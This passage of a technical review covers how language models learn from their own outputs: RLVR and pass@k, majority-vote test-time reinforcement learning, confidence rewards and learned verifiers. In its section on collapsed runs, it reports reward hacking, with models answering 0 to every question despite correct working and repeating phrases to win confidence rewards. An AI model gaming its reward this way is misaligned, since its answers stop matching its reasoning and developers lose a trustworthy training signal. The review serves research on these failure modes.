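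Lower randomness explains only part of the loss. When the team raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. Adding a penalty for drifting from the base model left pass@1 similar but made pass@128 much lower. In contrast, a model trained on solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, gained information from outside the loop and beat its base model at every k.

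### Lucky answers

One reply is that pass@k counts correct guesses as successes. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a problem as solved only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, the trained model DAPO-Qwen-32B beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

Guessing can't easily explain the programming results, because a wrong program is unlikely to pass all its tests by accident. Yue and colleagues also read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved. They found at least one sound argument for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On the harder AIME problems, they found one for five of the base model's six and four of the trained model's six.

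Wen and colleagues used another language model to judge the reasoning, with some manual checks. An occasional error by this judge matters most at large k, where a single wrongly accepted solution among 1,024 makes a problem count as solved. Their theorem that GRPO makes correct reasoning more probable assumes that each problem yields both correct and incorrect answers, so it doesn't cover problems that the model always fails.

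Wen and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by another team in which training improved pass@k up to k = 1,024, and the trained model kept its lead on recent programming problems. A guess is unlikely to be correct on those problems too, so RLVR doesn't always lower pass@k.

### Too much practice on solved problems

A later reply accepts that pass@k falls but disputes what the fall means. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, start from the fact that raising a problem's success probability p increases pass@k at a rate of

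k(1 − p)^(k−1)

If one of eight attempts at a problem is correct, the model's chance of success per attempt, p, is probably around 1/8, and pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can hardly improve pass@256, but it can still make the model's solutions less varied. Most of the training in a standard run is on such problems.

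The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for 20 passes through the data. During training, the share of problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. Between the 5th and the 20th pass, average pass@1 on two harder tests, Minerva and OlympiadBench, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%.

During this training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model could solve. When the team trained only on problems with no correct answer in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two tests.

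This last result was possible without correct answers to reinforce because Chen and colleagues gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and didn't subtract the group average. Training then makes the sampled wrong answers less probable, which leaves more probability for everything else, including correct answers. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), however, describes such problems as providing no reward-driven signal, and proposes a structured sequence of problems to get around this.

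They turned the idea into a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which gives most weight to problems the model rarely or never solves and skips those it solves reliably. The table compares it with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method.

| Test | pass@1: base, BBG | pass@256: base, REINFORCE, BBG |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5, 75.6 | 96.2, 92.0, 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5, 37.1 | 78.5, 68.7, 78.5 |
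| Minerva | 24.4, 37.1 | 80.9, 72.4, 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4, 9.9 | 53.3, 50.0, 63.3 |

On the first three tests, BBG prevented the loss at k = 256 but barely improved on the base model. The 10-point gain on AIME amounts to three of 30 problems. Stopping a related method after five passes instead of 20 was a simpler remedy. It raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 73.7% to 77.4% but lowered pass@1 by 2.2 points. All these results come from models of about 7 billion parameters and a single training set.

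### Disagreement in 2026

Newer papers still support both sides. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) presents a theory in which raising pass@1 lowers pass@k, but also cites researchers who argue that longer training expands what a model can solve. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed a model's final outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

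*What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its evidence against expansion "decisive". The evidence is an experiment in which training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. On a test with 30 problems, that drop in pass@64 would be one problem, which is far too little to be decisive.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 attempts in a row. So a problem can move from "unsolved" to "solved" because training raised a very small probability, or because of luck in sampling. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes the middle position that RLVR mostly improves selection on problems the base model can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability.

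## Pseudo-labels from confidence and majority vote

When training examples come without correct answers, a model's own best guesses can serve as labels. Image classifiers have learned from such guesses for more than a decade. Language models now do too, by favouring either the answers they are most confident in or the ones they give most often. With no correct answers to check the guesses against, a training set can lose rare cases and gain errors at the same time.

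### Image classifiers

In 2013, Dong-Hyun Lee proposed a simple way to train an image classifier with few labels. The network trains on labelled and unlabelled pictures together, and its current top prediction for each unlabelled picture serves as that picture's pseudo-label. The pseudo-labels start with zero weight, which increases during training, so the network learns from the labelled pictures before it learns from its own predictions.

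Later methods added a confidence threshold. FixMatch, published in 2020, uses a pseudo-label only if the network gives the predicted class a probability above a cutoff, typically 95%. It takes the label from a lightly altered copy of the image and trains the network to predict that label from a heavily distorted copy.

A confidence threshold can't filter out errors the network is confident about. Arazo and colleagues showed in 2020 that a network with naive pseudo-labelling overfits to its own incorrect labels, a problem called *confirmation bias*. If the network labels a ferret "cat", training on that label makes it more confident that the picture shows a cat, so the next round is less likely to correct the mistake. Arazo and colleagues reduced the bias by blending pairs of pictures and their labels, and by including a minimum number of correctly labelled pictures in every training batch.

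Thresholds also favour easy classes. Suppose a developer has 500 unlabelled photographs of cats and 500 of ferrets. With a 95% threshold, the classifier accepts 400 cats as cats but only 50 ferrets as ferrets, and it accepts another 25 ferrets as cats. Of the 475 accepted labels, 95% are correct but only 11% are "ferret", even though half of the photographs show ferrets.

The next classifier learns these proportions along with the appearance of the animals. In the accepted set, "cat" is 8.5 times as common as "ferret". If the classifier multiplies the odds of "cat" by the same factor, it gives a blurry picture only a 26% chance of showing a ferret when the chance should be 75%. Fewer ferret pictures then pass the threshold, and the imbalance grows. Eventually the classifier may label every picture "cat" with near-total confidence, and average confidence could rise throughout. A lower threshold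 for ferrets can slow the drift, but it also lets in more errors.

### Rewards for confidence

*Test-time adaptation* means updating a model on the unlabelled data it has to process. There may be no labelled examples to correct the model, so drift is a greater danger than in Lee's method. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested RENT, a method that rewards a language model for low uncertainty in its output, on five models and six benchmarks. Accuracy ended up higher than at the start in 7 of the 30 combinations and lower in 12. In the other 11, training collapsed before the end.

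Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested a related reward, *self-certainty*, which measures how far a model's next-word probabilities are from uniform. It failed in a similar way, with performance collapsing in every setting they tried. In *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), one model trained to minimise uncertainty repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Repetition is an easy way to earn this reward because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict.

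### Majority vote as an answer key

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced *test-time reinforcement learning*, which uses votes instead. The model samples many solutions to each question. Solutions that reach the most common final answer get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. The model trains on the test questions themselves but never sees the correct answers. Shafayat and colleagues (2025) described a similar method in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* and expected the votes to remain useful as long as the majority answer was more accurate than a single attempt.

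On any single question, however, the vote strengthens the most common answer whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 40% and another wrong answer 10%. Each update doubles the share of the most common answer, then rescales all three shares to total 100%.

| Rounds of training | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other wrong answer |
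|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 67% | 27% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.08% | 0.02% |

The chance that at least one of eight attempts is right falls from 98% at the start to 0.6% after ten rounds. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a general proof that majority-vote rewards push the probability of the initially most likely answer towards 1.

With a limited number of samples, the most likely answer doesn't always win the vote. In the example, the right answer would win the first vote about 27% of the time with 32 samples, 20% with 64 and less than 0.1% with 1,000. More samples therefore make this label less likely to be right, although the opposite would be true if the right answer had the 50% share.

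Wang and colleagues separate these two sources of error for questions with two possible answers. If the model is right with probability p, the chance that a vote of m samples differs from the model's true majority is at most

exp(−2m(p − ½)²)

This error shrinks quickly as m grows. But on questions where p is below ½, the majority answer would be wrong even with unlimited samples.

Once all of a model's solutions to a question give the same answer, GRPO assigns each solution a weight of zero, as it does when an answer key rejects every attempt. Training on other questions can still change a wrong answer, but training on that question no longer helps correct it.

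### Runs that collapsed

According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Shafayat and colleagues found that majority-vote training can improve a model at first but later collapse as the model learns to exploit its own pseudo-labels.

Rahman and colleagues observed such exploitation in one run, where they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science questions with 16 solutions per vote. The model improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846, it was giving the final answer 0 to every question, so its solutions agreed with each other and earned the full reward.

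The two written solutions shown in the paper still contain the correct result, but the model gave 0 as its final answer to both problems. In one, it calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose. In the other, it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel. Zhang and colleagues found the same behaviour in a separate experiment, where a model trained by majority vote calculated 109 + 33 = 142 and then answered 0. In these examples, the models could still solve the problems, but their final answers no longer depended on their working.

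In the worked example, the model settles on a separate wrong answer for each question. Giving the same answer to every question, such as 0, is a more powerful shortcut because it produces agreement on all questions at once, including ones the model has never seen.

In another run, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME25, the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. The share of solutions that agreed with the majority rose to nearly 100%, but the majority answer was almost never right, and accuracy fell to zero. The run shows that agreement can rise without correctness, but accuracy had little room to fall because it started at 0.8%, about a quarter of one problem.

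The same model lost much more on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, where its accuracy fell from 39.5% to 10.9%. The questions have up to ten options, so a model that always chose the same letter would score close to this. The model may have done that, as the multiple-choice counterpart of answering 0, but the score alone isn't enough to confirm this.

The table shows the accuracy of all five models on two of the six benchmarks. The three values are for the original model, the model rewarded for confidence (RENT) and the model rewarded for agreeing with the majority (TTRL).

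| Model | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro, mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 50.7, 55.7, 62.3 | 39.5, 5.2, 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.5, 56.5, 70.9 | 53.6, 46.4, 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.0, collapsed, 79.5 | 72.4, collapsed, 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 73.2, 64.8, 77.9 | 55.2, 60.8, 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.3, collapsed, 57.4 | 43.5, 15.4, collapsed |

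### Gains without correct answers

Majority voting improved all five models on MATH-500. Across the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, it raised accuracy in 23, lowered it in 4 and collapsed in 3. Wang and colleagues reported results after a fixed amount of training, rather than at the point where each model scored best.

Gains were larger in other experiments. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026), majority voting raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 from 32.7% to 73.0%. Some of this gain probably comes from learning to follow instructions and present an answer. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 73.2% before voting, and voting added less than 5 points.

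As with answer-key training, the gains can come with a loss of variety. In Wang and colleagues' results, five of the eight AIME scores from majority-vote runs that didn't collapse are whole multiples of one thirtieth, such as 13.3% and 20.0%. Each score is an average over 32 attempts at 30 problems, so it could easily fall between these values. The pattern suggests that the models had become either always right or always wrong on each problem. If so, pass@32 would equal pass@1, and further attempts wouldn't solve any more problems.

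A model can also end up better than the votes that trained it, as Zuo and colleagues found. In one of their runs, the majority answer among 64 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of MATH-500 problems before training and 85.2% after. The average single attempt after training was also more accurate than the original majority. Votes on some questions must have improved answers to others, because wrong majorities would otherwise have stayed wrong.

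### Why wrong votes can cancel out

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains such gains by how questions in a batch combine. Each question contributes a *gradient*, a proposed change to the model's weights, and training applies the sum. The gradients from correct labels partly point in the same direction, so they add up, while the errors from wrong votes have little in common and mostly cancel.

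If B gradients have a typical length s and an average alignment a, the length of their sum is

s × √(B × (1 + (B − 1)a))

An alignment of 0 means the directions are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. The sum of 256 gradients of length 1 has a length of 16 if their alignment is 0 and 41 if it is 0.022. Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment of 0.022 for correct labels in Qwen3-4B-Base, on questions where the model's majority answer was right. The errors introduced by voting had an alignment of at most 0.0004, similar to that of random rewards.

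In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient also accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that question. According to a calculation for small steps, the combined update from the first training batch made correct answers more likely on 82% of the 76 questions whose majority answer was wrong.

To test whether the kind of error matters more than the number of errors, the team corrupted correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. When they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, the expected update still pointed in the right direction. They then flipped about the same share by a fixed rule, withholding rewards from the longest correct solutions and giving them to the shortest wrong ones. The cosine between the corrupted and correct updates fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction. When they flipped 31% by this rule, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed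 slightly away from the correct one.

Actual training produced some of the expected corrections. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of majority-vote training on other problems, it was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as would be expected from resampling without training. Only 4.4% of the majority answers that had been correct became wrong.

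Training on correct answers still worked better than training on majority votes. Over the 20 steps, majority accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with an answer key. The gap was smaller for single attempts, whose accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with the answer key. The voting errors also accumulated slightly faster across steps than unrelated errors would. The gradient measurements cover five models, but the training runs cover only Qwen3-4B-Base.

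Rahman and colleagues found a similar tolerance for wrong labels in longer runs. They replaced some correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama models got worse at 50%. But the team chose these labels before training, so they stayed the same when the model's answers changed, unlike labels set by majority vote during training.

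The batch theory also helps explain why answering 0 is so damaging. The push towards 0 is the same for every question, so the pushes add up instead of cancelling out. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when many questions share an error, as with common misconceptions, or when training returns to the same questions until their errors accumulate. The AIME25 run that ended at zero accuracy was allowed up to 240 passes through 30 problems.

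### Conditions for success

The accuracy of majority-vote labels depends on how often the model's most common answer is right, not on how often the model is right overall. If a model answers a question correctly in 20% of its attempts, the vote is still correct as long as no single wrong answer appears in more than 5%. But the vote is wrong when a model gives the right answer in 40% of its attempts and the same wrong answer in 50%.

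Liao and colleagues report that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder. In their results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this limited how much the model learned from majority-vote training on hard problems. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 95.0% on the easiest of the five levels of MATH-500, but only from 22.3% to 47.0% on the hardest, so the gap between the two levels grew from 4 to 48 points.

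A model with good initial accuracy can still get worse, as the fall from 39.5% to 10.9% on MMLU-Pro shows. Its earlier training also matters. In Rahman and colleagues' comparison, only a Qwen model specialised in mathematics improved under majority voting. Llama-3.2-3B also began to improve under voting once the team had trained it on 43,500 worked solutions with detailed reasoning, but training on short final solutions to the same questions didn't help. Adding 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before the worked solutions made the gains larger.

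Varied output doesn't show that a model is ready to learn from its own majority votes. When Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight mathematics problems with correct answers, Llama's solutions remained more varied than Qwen's, but Llama generalized less well to new problems. Many of its correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them.

Wang and colleagues compared votes of 16, 32 and 64 samples on AMC, another mathematics competition, and found that larger votes gave more consistent labels and steadier training. Their formula implies that adding samples can't correct the label when the model's most common answer is wrong.

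The length of training may decide which result a researcher sees. Wilson and colleagues observed 20 steps, whereas Qwen2.5-3B collapsed only after 500. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, also report early success followed by collapse. The collapse on the 30 problems of AIME25 shows that small datasets do not always prevent this, although they present them as a way to do so. A developer cannot rely on the reward to decide when to stop, because it can keep rising as accuracy falls, but testing the model on a few questions with known answers would reveal the fall.

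### Teachers, rephrasing, tools and caches

Most methods for stabilising the loop make it harder for a model to earn rewards just by agreeing with itself. The table shows some of their best and worst results. The last column gives the accuracy after training with correct answers, where the researchers reported it. DAPO-14k is a set of about 14,000 mathematics questions.

| Method | Model and training questions | Test | Without it | With it | Correct answers |
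|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow teacher | Qwen3-4B, DAPO-14k | GSM8K | 64.1 | 91.9 | 85.1 |
| Slow teacher | Qwen3-8B, DAPO-14k | AMC | 50.0 | 54.4 | 61.8 |
| Rephrased questions | Qwen3-8B, MATH | GSM8K | 89.8 | 93.7 | 87.3 |
| Rephrased questions | Qwen3-8B, DAPO-14k | GSM8K | 91.7 | 88.0 | 87.2 |
| Tool-checked votes | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, test questions | AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 20.8 | – |
| Tool-checked votes | Qwen3-4B, test questions | MATH-500 | 88.4 | 89.5 | – |
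| Cached answers | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, test questions | MATH-500 | 56.3 | 58.4 | – |

Zhang and colleagues tested the first two methods. In one, a second copy of the model, the teacher, supplies the votes. After each step, its weights move slightly towards those of the model in training:

new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × current model

The value of α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. If the current model stayed fixed, the teacher would need about 69 steps to close half the gap between them at first, and about 6,900 at the end. A model that starts answering 0 therefore gets no reward for it unless the teacher's majority answer is also 0.

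Training with the slow teacher remained stable on both main training sets. It beat training with correct answers on the relatively easy GSM8K but did clearly worse on harder competition problems. A frozen teacher was less useful. When Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained on DAPO-14k, its accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.8% with the slow teacher and 45.0% with a frozen one. Wilson and colleagues also found that votes from a frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as current votes but produced much less of the correct update.

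In the second method, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases each question. The majority answer to each version then becomes the label for the other. This prevented collapse on MATH but not on DAPO-14k. A model that answered 0 to every question would still match its labels, because the majority answer to both versions would be 0. Much of the benefit on MATH may come from having more questions. Training Qwen3-8B on both versions, each labeled with its own majority answer, gave 93.5% on GSM8K, compared with 93.7% with exchanged labels.

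Wang and colleagues tested an early version of the rephrasing method. It beat ordinary majority voting in only 2 of the 30 combinations and did worse in 23.

Checking votes with a tool adds evidence from outside the training loop. Liao and colleagues have a language model turn each solution into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the solution's final answer, the solution gets extra votes. Suppose 16 of 32 solutions give the same wrong answer and 13 give the right one. If each confirmed solution counts four times, and the program confirms 2 of the wrong solutions and 8 of the right ones, the right answer wins by 37 votes to 22.

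The method raised the average scores of all five tested models by 1.5 to 2.9 points. The largest gain on a single test was 5 points on AIME 2024, or one and a half problems out of 30. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 0.2 points on the easiest level and 2 points on the hardest, where wrong majorities are most common. A program can still confirm a wrong answer if it contains the same misreading of the question as the solution.

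Wang and colleagues cache a model's solutions to a question the first time they all agree. If a later majority disagrees, the model trains on the cached solutions instead of the new vote. This reduces the loss of earlier skills, but it can also preserve a unanimous mistake. The table shows a modest gain of 2.1 points from the cache. Ordinary majority voting scored 57.4% on the same test, between the results with and without the cache.

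The cache is part of a larger method that also makes more cautious updates when a vote is close. The full method matched or beat the best of the three alternatives in 24 of the 30 combinations. On the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 39.5% to 45.3%, whereas ordinary voting reduced it to 10.9%. But both models that collapsed on AIME25 with ordinary voting also collapsed with this method. They started with accuracies of 0.8% and 0.3%, so they had hardly any correct answers to preserve.

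Another approach is to accept fewer majority-vote labels. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes using an answer as a positive label only when agreement is strong, and adding negative labels to rule out other answers. Requiring strong agreement excludes many doubtful labels, but like a confidence threshold for images, it favours easy cases, because it also removes positive examples for the hard questions on which a model's answers are most divided.

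## Learned verifiers as filters

Majority voting only tests whether a model's answers agree with each other, and few tasks have an answer key. For summaries, essays or images, developers often use a trained model to select outputs for the next training set.

Such a verifier can be useful because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. For example, finding the eigenvalues of a matrix takes a long calculation, but they must add up to the sum of the numbers on its diagonal, so comparing the two sums reveals most wrong answers. Summaries have no such shortcut, but a reader can notice a false statement in a summary without being able to write a better one.

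A learned verifier can't add outputs that the generator never produced, but its choices reflect its own training data. If the verifier learned from 60,000 real images and the generator from 500, the accepted images will partly reflect the larger collection. If both learned from the same data, the verifier provides less new information and is more likely to share the generator's errors.

### Two kinds of verifier error

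Suppose 30% of a model's outputs are correct, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, it accepts 270 correct and 140 wrong ones, so 66% of the accepted set is correct. If the next model reproduces this mix and the verifier's errors are random, another round of filtering raises the share to 90%, and a third raises it to 97.5%.

But a trained verifier tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose the 140 wrong outputs all have a flaw that the verifier never detects, such as a confident tone that hides a missing step. The next model learns this flaw, and the verifier accepts every output that has it. The correct share then stays at 66%, no matter how many rounds follow.

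A verifier can also do lasting harm by rejecting correct outputs. Suppose all of a model's solutions are correct, but 10% are in an unusual style. The verifier accepts 95% of the common solutions and 50% of the unusual ones, and each new model reproduces the accepted mix of styles. Each round then multiplies the odds of the unusual style by 50/95.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
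| Unusual style | 10% | 5.5% | 3.0% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

After five rounds, the unusual style makes up just under 0.5% of the output. Accuracy is 100% throughout, and the verifier's acceptance rate rises from 90.5% to almost 95%, so a developer who watched only these two figures would see no sign of a problem.

### How good a verifier must be

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full treatment of how the verifier's accuracy affects the next model, although developers were already filtering synthetic data. Its theory covers examples from two classes, each with a Gaussian distribution. A generator labels the examples, a verifier discards some of them, and a simple classifier learns from the rest.

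If the verifier accepts a share *a* of the correct labels and a share *w* of the wrong ones, the result depends on the *breakdown point*:

breakdown point = a / (a + w)

The breakdown point is the generator error rate at which half of the accepted labels are wrong. Below it, the classifier becomes perfectly accurate with unlimited data, because random errors cancel out while most accepted labels are correct. Above it, the classifier learns the exact opposite of the correct labels.

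For the verifier that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, the breakdown point is 82%. It would be 50% without a filter and 100% with a perfect verifier. An imperfect verifier can therefore be good enough even if most of the generator's labels are wrong.

However, this depends on the errors being random. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that treating synthetic data as noisy labels ignores how a real generator's errors depend on its inputs. If the errors follow a pattern, as with the undetected flaw, more data will teach the next model that pattern. Even in simulations by Feng and colleagues, a weak verifier gave better results with about 10,000 selected examples than with more.

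The breakdown point is also a practical measure of a verifier's usefulness, because a developer can estimate it before training by checking how many correct and wrong outputs the verifier accepts in a sample. But the breakdown point doesn't show which correct outputs the verifier rejects. If the verifier in the second example also accepted 20% of wrong solutions, its breakdown point would rise slightly, from 81.9% to 82.6%, even though the unusual style would disappear.

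### Eigenvalues and news summaries

Feng and colleagues tested their measure on a transformer that predicts the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices. They trained this generator on 200,000 correct examples, then used beam search to produce up to 50 candidate answers per matrix. The table shows how often its answers were close enough to the correct values. The first results column is for greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at every step.

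| Allowed error | Greedy answer | Model's choice from 50 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 66.9% | 65.9% | 90.4% |
| 1% | 20.2% | 19.2% | 60.4% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 22.9% |

With a 1% tolerance, the 50 candidates included a correct answer for three times as many matrices as greedy decoding solved. Some of this gain comes from having 50 guesses, as with pass@k. But a verifier that recognised the correct candidates could select them for training, whereas the model's own perplexity ranking did not help find them.

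The team then trained new transformers on as many as 10 million of the generator's greedy predictions. Without filtering, even the largest dataset, 50 times the size of the original, produced a model worse than the generator. When a verifier accepted only predictions within 1% of the correct values, accuracy nearly doubled.

Feng and colleagues also tested verifiers that accepted every correct prediction and a random share of the wrong ones. The new model began to outperform the generator at a breakdown point of about 0.65, which corresponds to accepting 54% of the wrong predictions. The researchers describe 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate, as their theory would suggest, but that rate was about 80%. The filter therefore helped at a lower breakdown point than the theory implies, when only about a third of the accepted predictions were correct.

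The second experiment used news summaries, for which there is no single correct answer. The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on one eighth of a collection of 307,000 articles with professional summaries. The model then summarised all the articles, and the team compared several ways of selecting summaries for training:

- A program chose the summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones, as measured by a score called ROUGE-1.
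- Llama-3, fine-tuned to write better summaries than the generator, chose those it found most predictable.
- The generator itself chose those it found most predictable.
- As a control, the team selected summaries at random.

Selection by ROUGE-1 worked best. Training on the top eighth of the generated summaries gave a better model than training on all the professional ones. But this filter requires a professional summary for every article, so it still depends on human work. The team also scored the final models with ROUGE-1, which favours a filter based on the same score.

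Selecting Llama-2's summaries with Llama-3 worked no better than selecting them at random, even though Llama-3 generated better summaries itself. When Llama-2 selected from its own summaries, the model trained on that selection outperformed Llama-2. Feng and colleagues suggest that self-selection favoured summaries that were easy to learn, while Llama-3's selections were less closely related to Llama-2's text. The breakdown points, adapted to a score that doesn't divide summaries sharply into right and wrong, predicted this order.

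Self-selection helped with summaries but not with eigenvalues, probably because the generator could choose among articles it had not been trained on. These articles brought new information into the loop. For eigenvalues, it could only choose among its own answers to the same matrix.

### Where a biased verifier leads

Feng and colleagues studied a single round of filtering, while Yi and colleagues studied a model that repeatedly learns from outputs accepted by the same imperfect verifier. They used linear regression, with a verifier that accepts a label if it is close enough to the verifier's own prediction. The *knowledge center* is the set of weights the verifier predicts with, and the verifier's bias is the distance from this center to the true weights.

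Estimating a single number is enough to show the effect. Suppose the true value is 20. Each model generates values around its estimate, with a standard deviation of 1. The verifier's estimate is 20.2, and it accepts only values within 1 of that. The average of the accepted values becomes the next model's estimate. The table shows the results with unlimited samples.

| First estimate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
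|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.50 | 20.29 | 20.23 | 20.21 | 20.20 |
| 19.60 | 20.03 | 20.15 | 20.19 | 20.20 |
| 20.10 | 20.17 | 20.19 | 20.20 | 20.20 |

All three estimates end at 20.20, the verifier's centre. The first improves and then levels off. The second almost reaches the true value in one round but then moves away from it, and the third gets steadily worse. With unlimited samples and no verifier, each estimate would stay where it started.

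Each round leaves about 29% of the gap between the estimate and the verifier's centre. If the verifier accepted values within 2 of its centre instead of 1, each round would leave 77%. Yi and colleagues prove that in their regression model, too, a stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change where the loop ends. The proof requires the number of accepted examples to keep growing, because otherwise some sampling noise remains.

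The early improvement comes from a trade-off between bias and variance. For small errors in a single number, the expected squared error after one round is roughly

m²V + (1 − m)²b² + mσ²/n

Here V is the first model's expected squared error, b is the verifier's bias, m is the share of the gap that remains after a round, and σ²/n is the sampling error of an average of n values. Filtering shrinks the first model's random error but adds part of the verifier's bias.

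With m = 0.29 and unlimited samples, one round of filtering helps if the verifier's bias is less than 1.35 times the first model's typical error. A verifier can therefore be somewhat less accurate than the model and still improve it, because their errors partly cancel. In the long run, filtering helps only if the verifier's bias is smaller than the model's original error.

Yi and colleagues also tested filtering on image generation. They trained a variational autoencoder on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own images. They trained the verifier on up to 60,000 real digits and an equal number of synthetic ones. In each round, they kept the 10% of images of each digit that the verifier rated most realistic, so that easily drawn digits wouldn't displace the others.

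With the strongest verifier, the FID fell to 21.17 at best, compared with 17.56 for an autoencoder trained directly on all 60,000 real digits. Retraining without a filter severely damaged the images. With weaker verifiers, image quality plateaued early or even declined. The team attributes the strongest verifier's plateau partly to the small original dataset and partly to the verifier rejecting shapes that were harder to generate.

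In another test, a language model with 135 million parameters was trained on its own news summaries for 15 rounds. Filtering the summaries by ROUGE-1 raised the model's score for several rounds before it levelled off. Without a filter, the score fluctuated around its starting value but didn't collapse.

Even a verifier that knows the correct answers can be too strict. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, studied a regression model that adds random noise to its predictions before a perfect verifier checks them. With little noise, the accepted examples are mostly those on which the model was already accurate, so they contain little information about its errors. Moderate noise sometimes moves a wrong prediction close to the correct value, and the next model can learn from the resulting label. With too much noise, the error rises again.

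When training updated only some of the weights, tightening the filter reduced the error at first but then increased it. A stricter filter leaves fewer examples, and errors in the frozen weights also affect which examples pass.

### Filtering by the model's own confidence

A model could also filter its output by its own internal confidence, without a second model or any outside data. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) claim in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* that this can prevent collapse even when all the training data are synthetic. They prove limits on how much error can build up with finite samples and describe conditions under which language model training remains stable.

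Such a filter can improve the data only if the model is more confident in its good outputs than in its bad ones, which depends on how good the model was to begin with. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a related theoretical paper, finds that the result of a single self-rewarded update depends critically on the initial model's quality.

In the OLMo-2 experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, training on the most predictable third of the model's output worked no better than training on the middle third, which suggests that confidence doesn't always identify useful text. The experiment covered only one round, so it can't refute a limit on error over many rounds. But together with the eigenvalue results, it gives reason to doubt that a language model's confidence will meet the necessary condition on a given task.

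Confidence depends on how common something is as well as whether it is correct. Like top-p sampling, a filter that removed the least probable 5% of the pet sentences would remove every sentence about parrots and ferrets, even though they were all accurate. A guarantee about average error can therefore hold even as rare cases disappear from the data.

### Selection by preference

People also act as verifiers when they choose what to publish. Midjourney and similar services generate several images for a request, and users may post only the one they like best. If later models train on the posted images, they learn those preferences. A *reward model*, which is trained to predict people's choices, can make the selection automatically.

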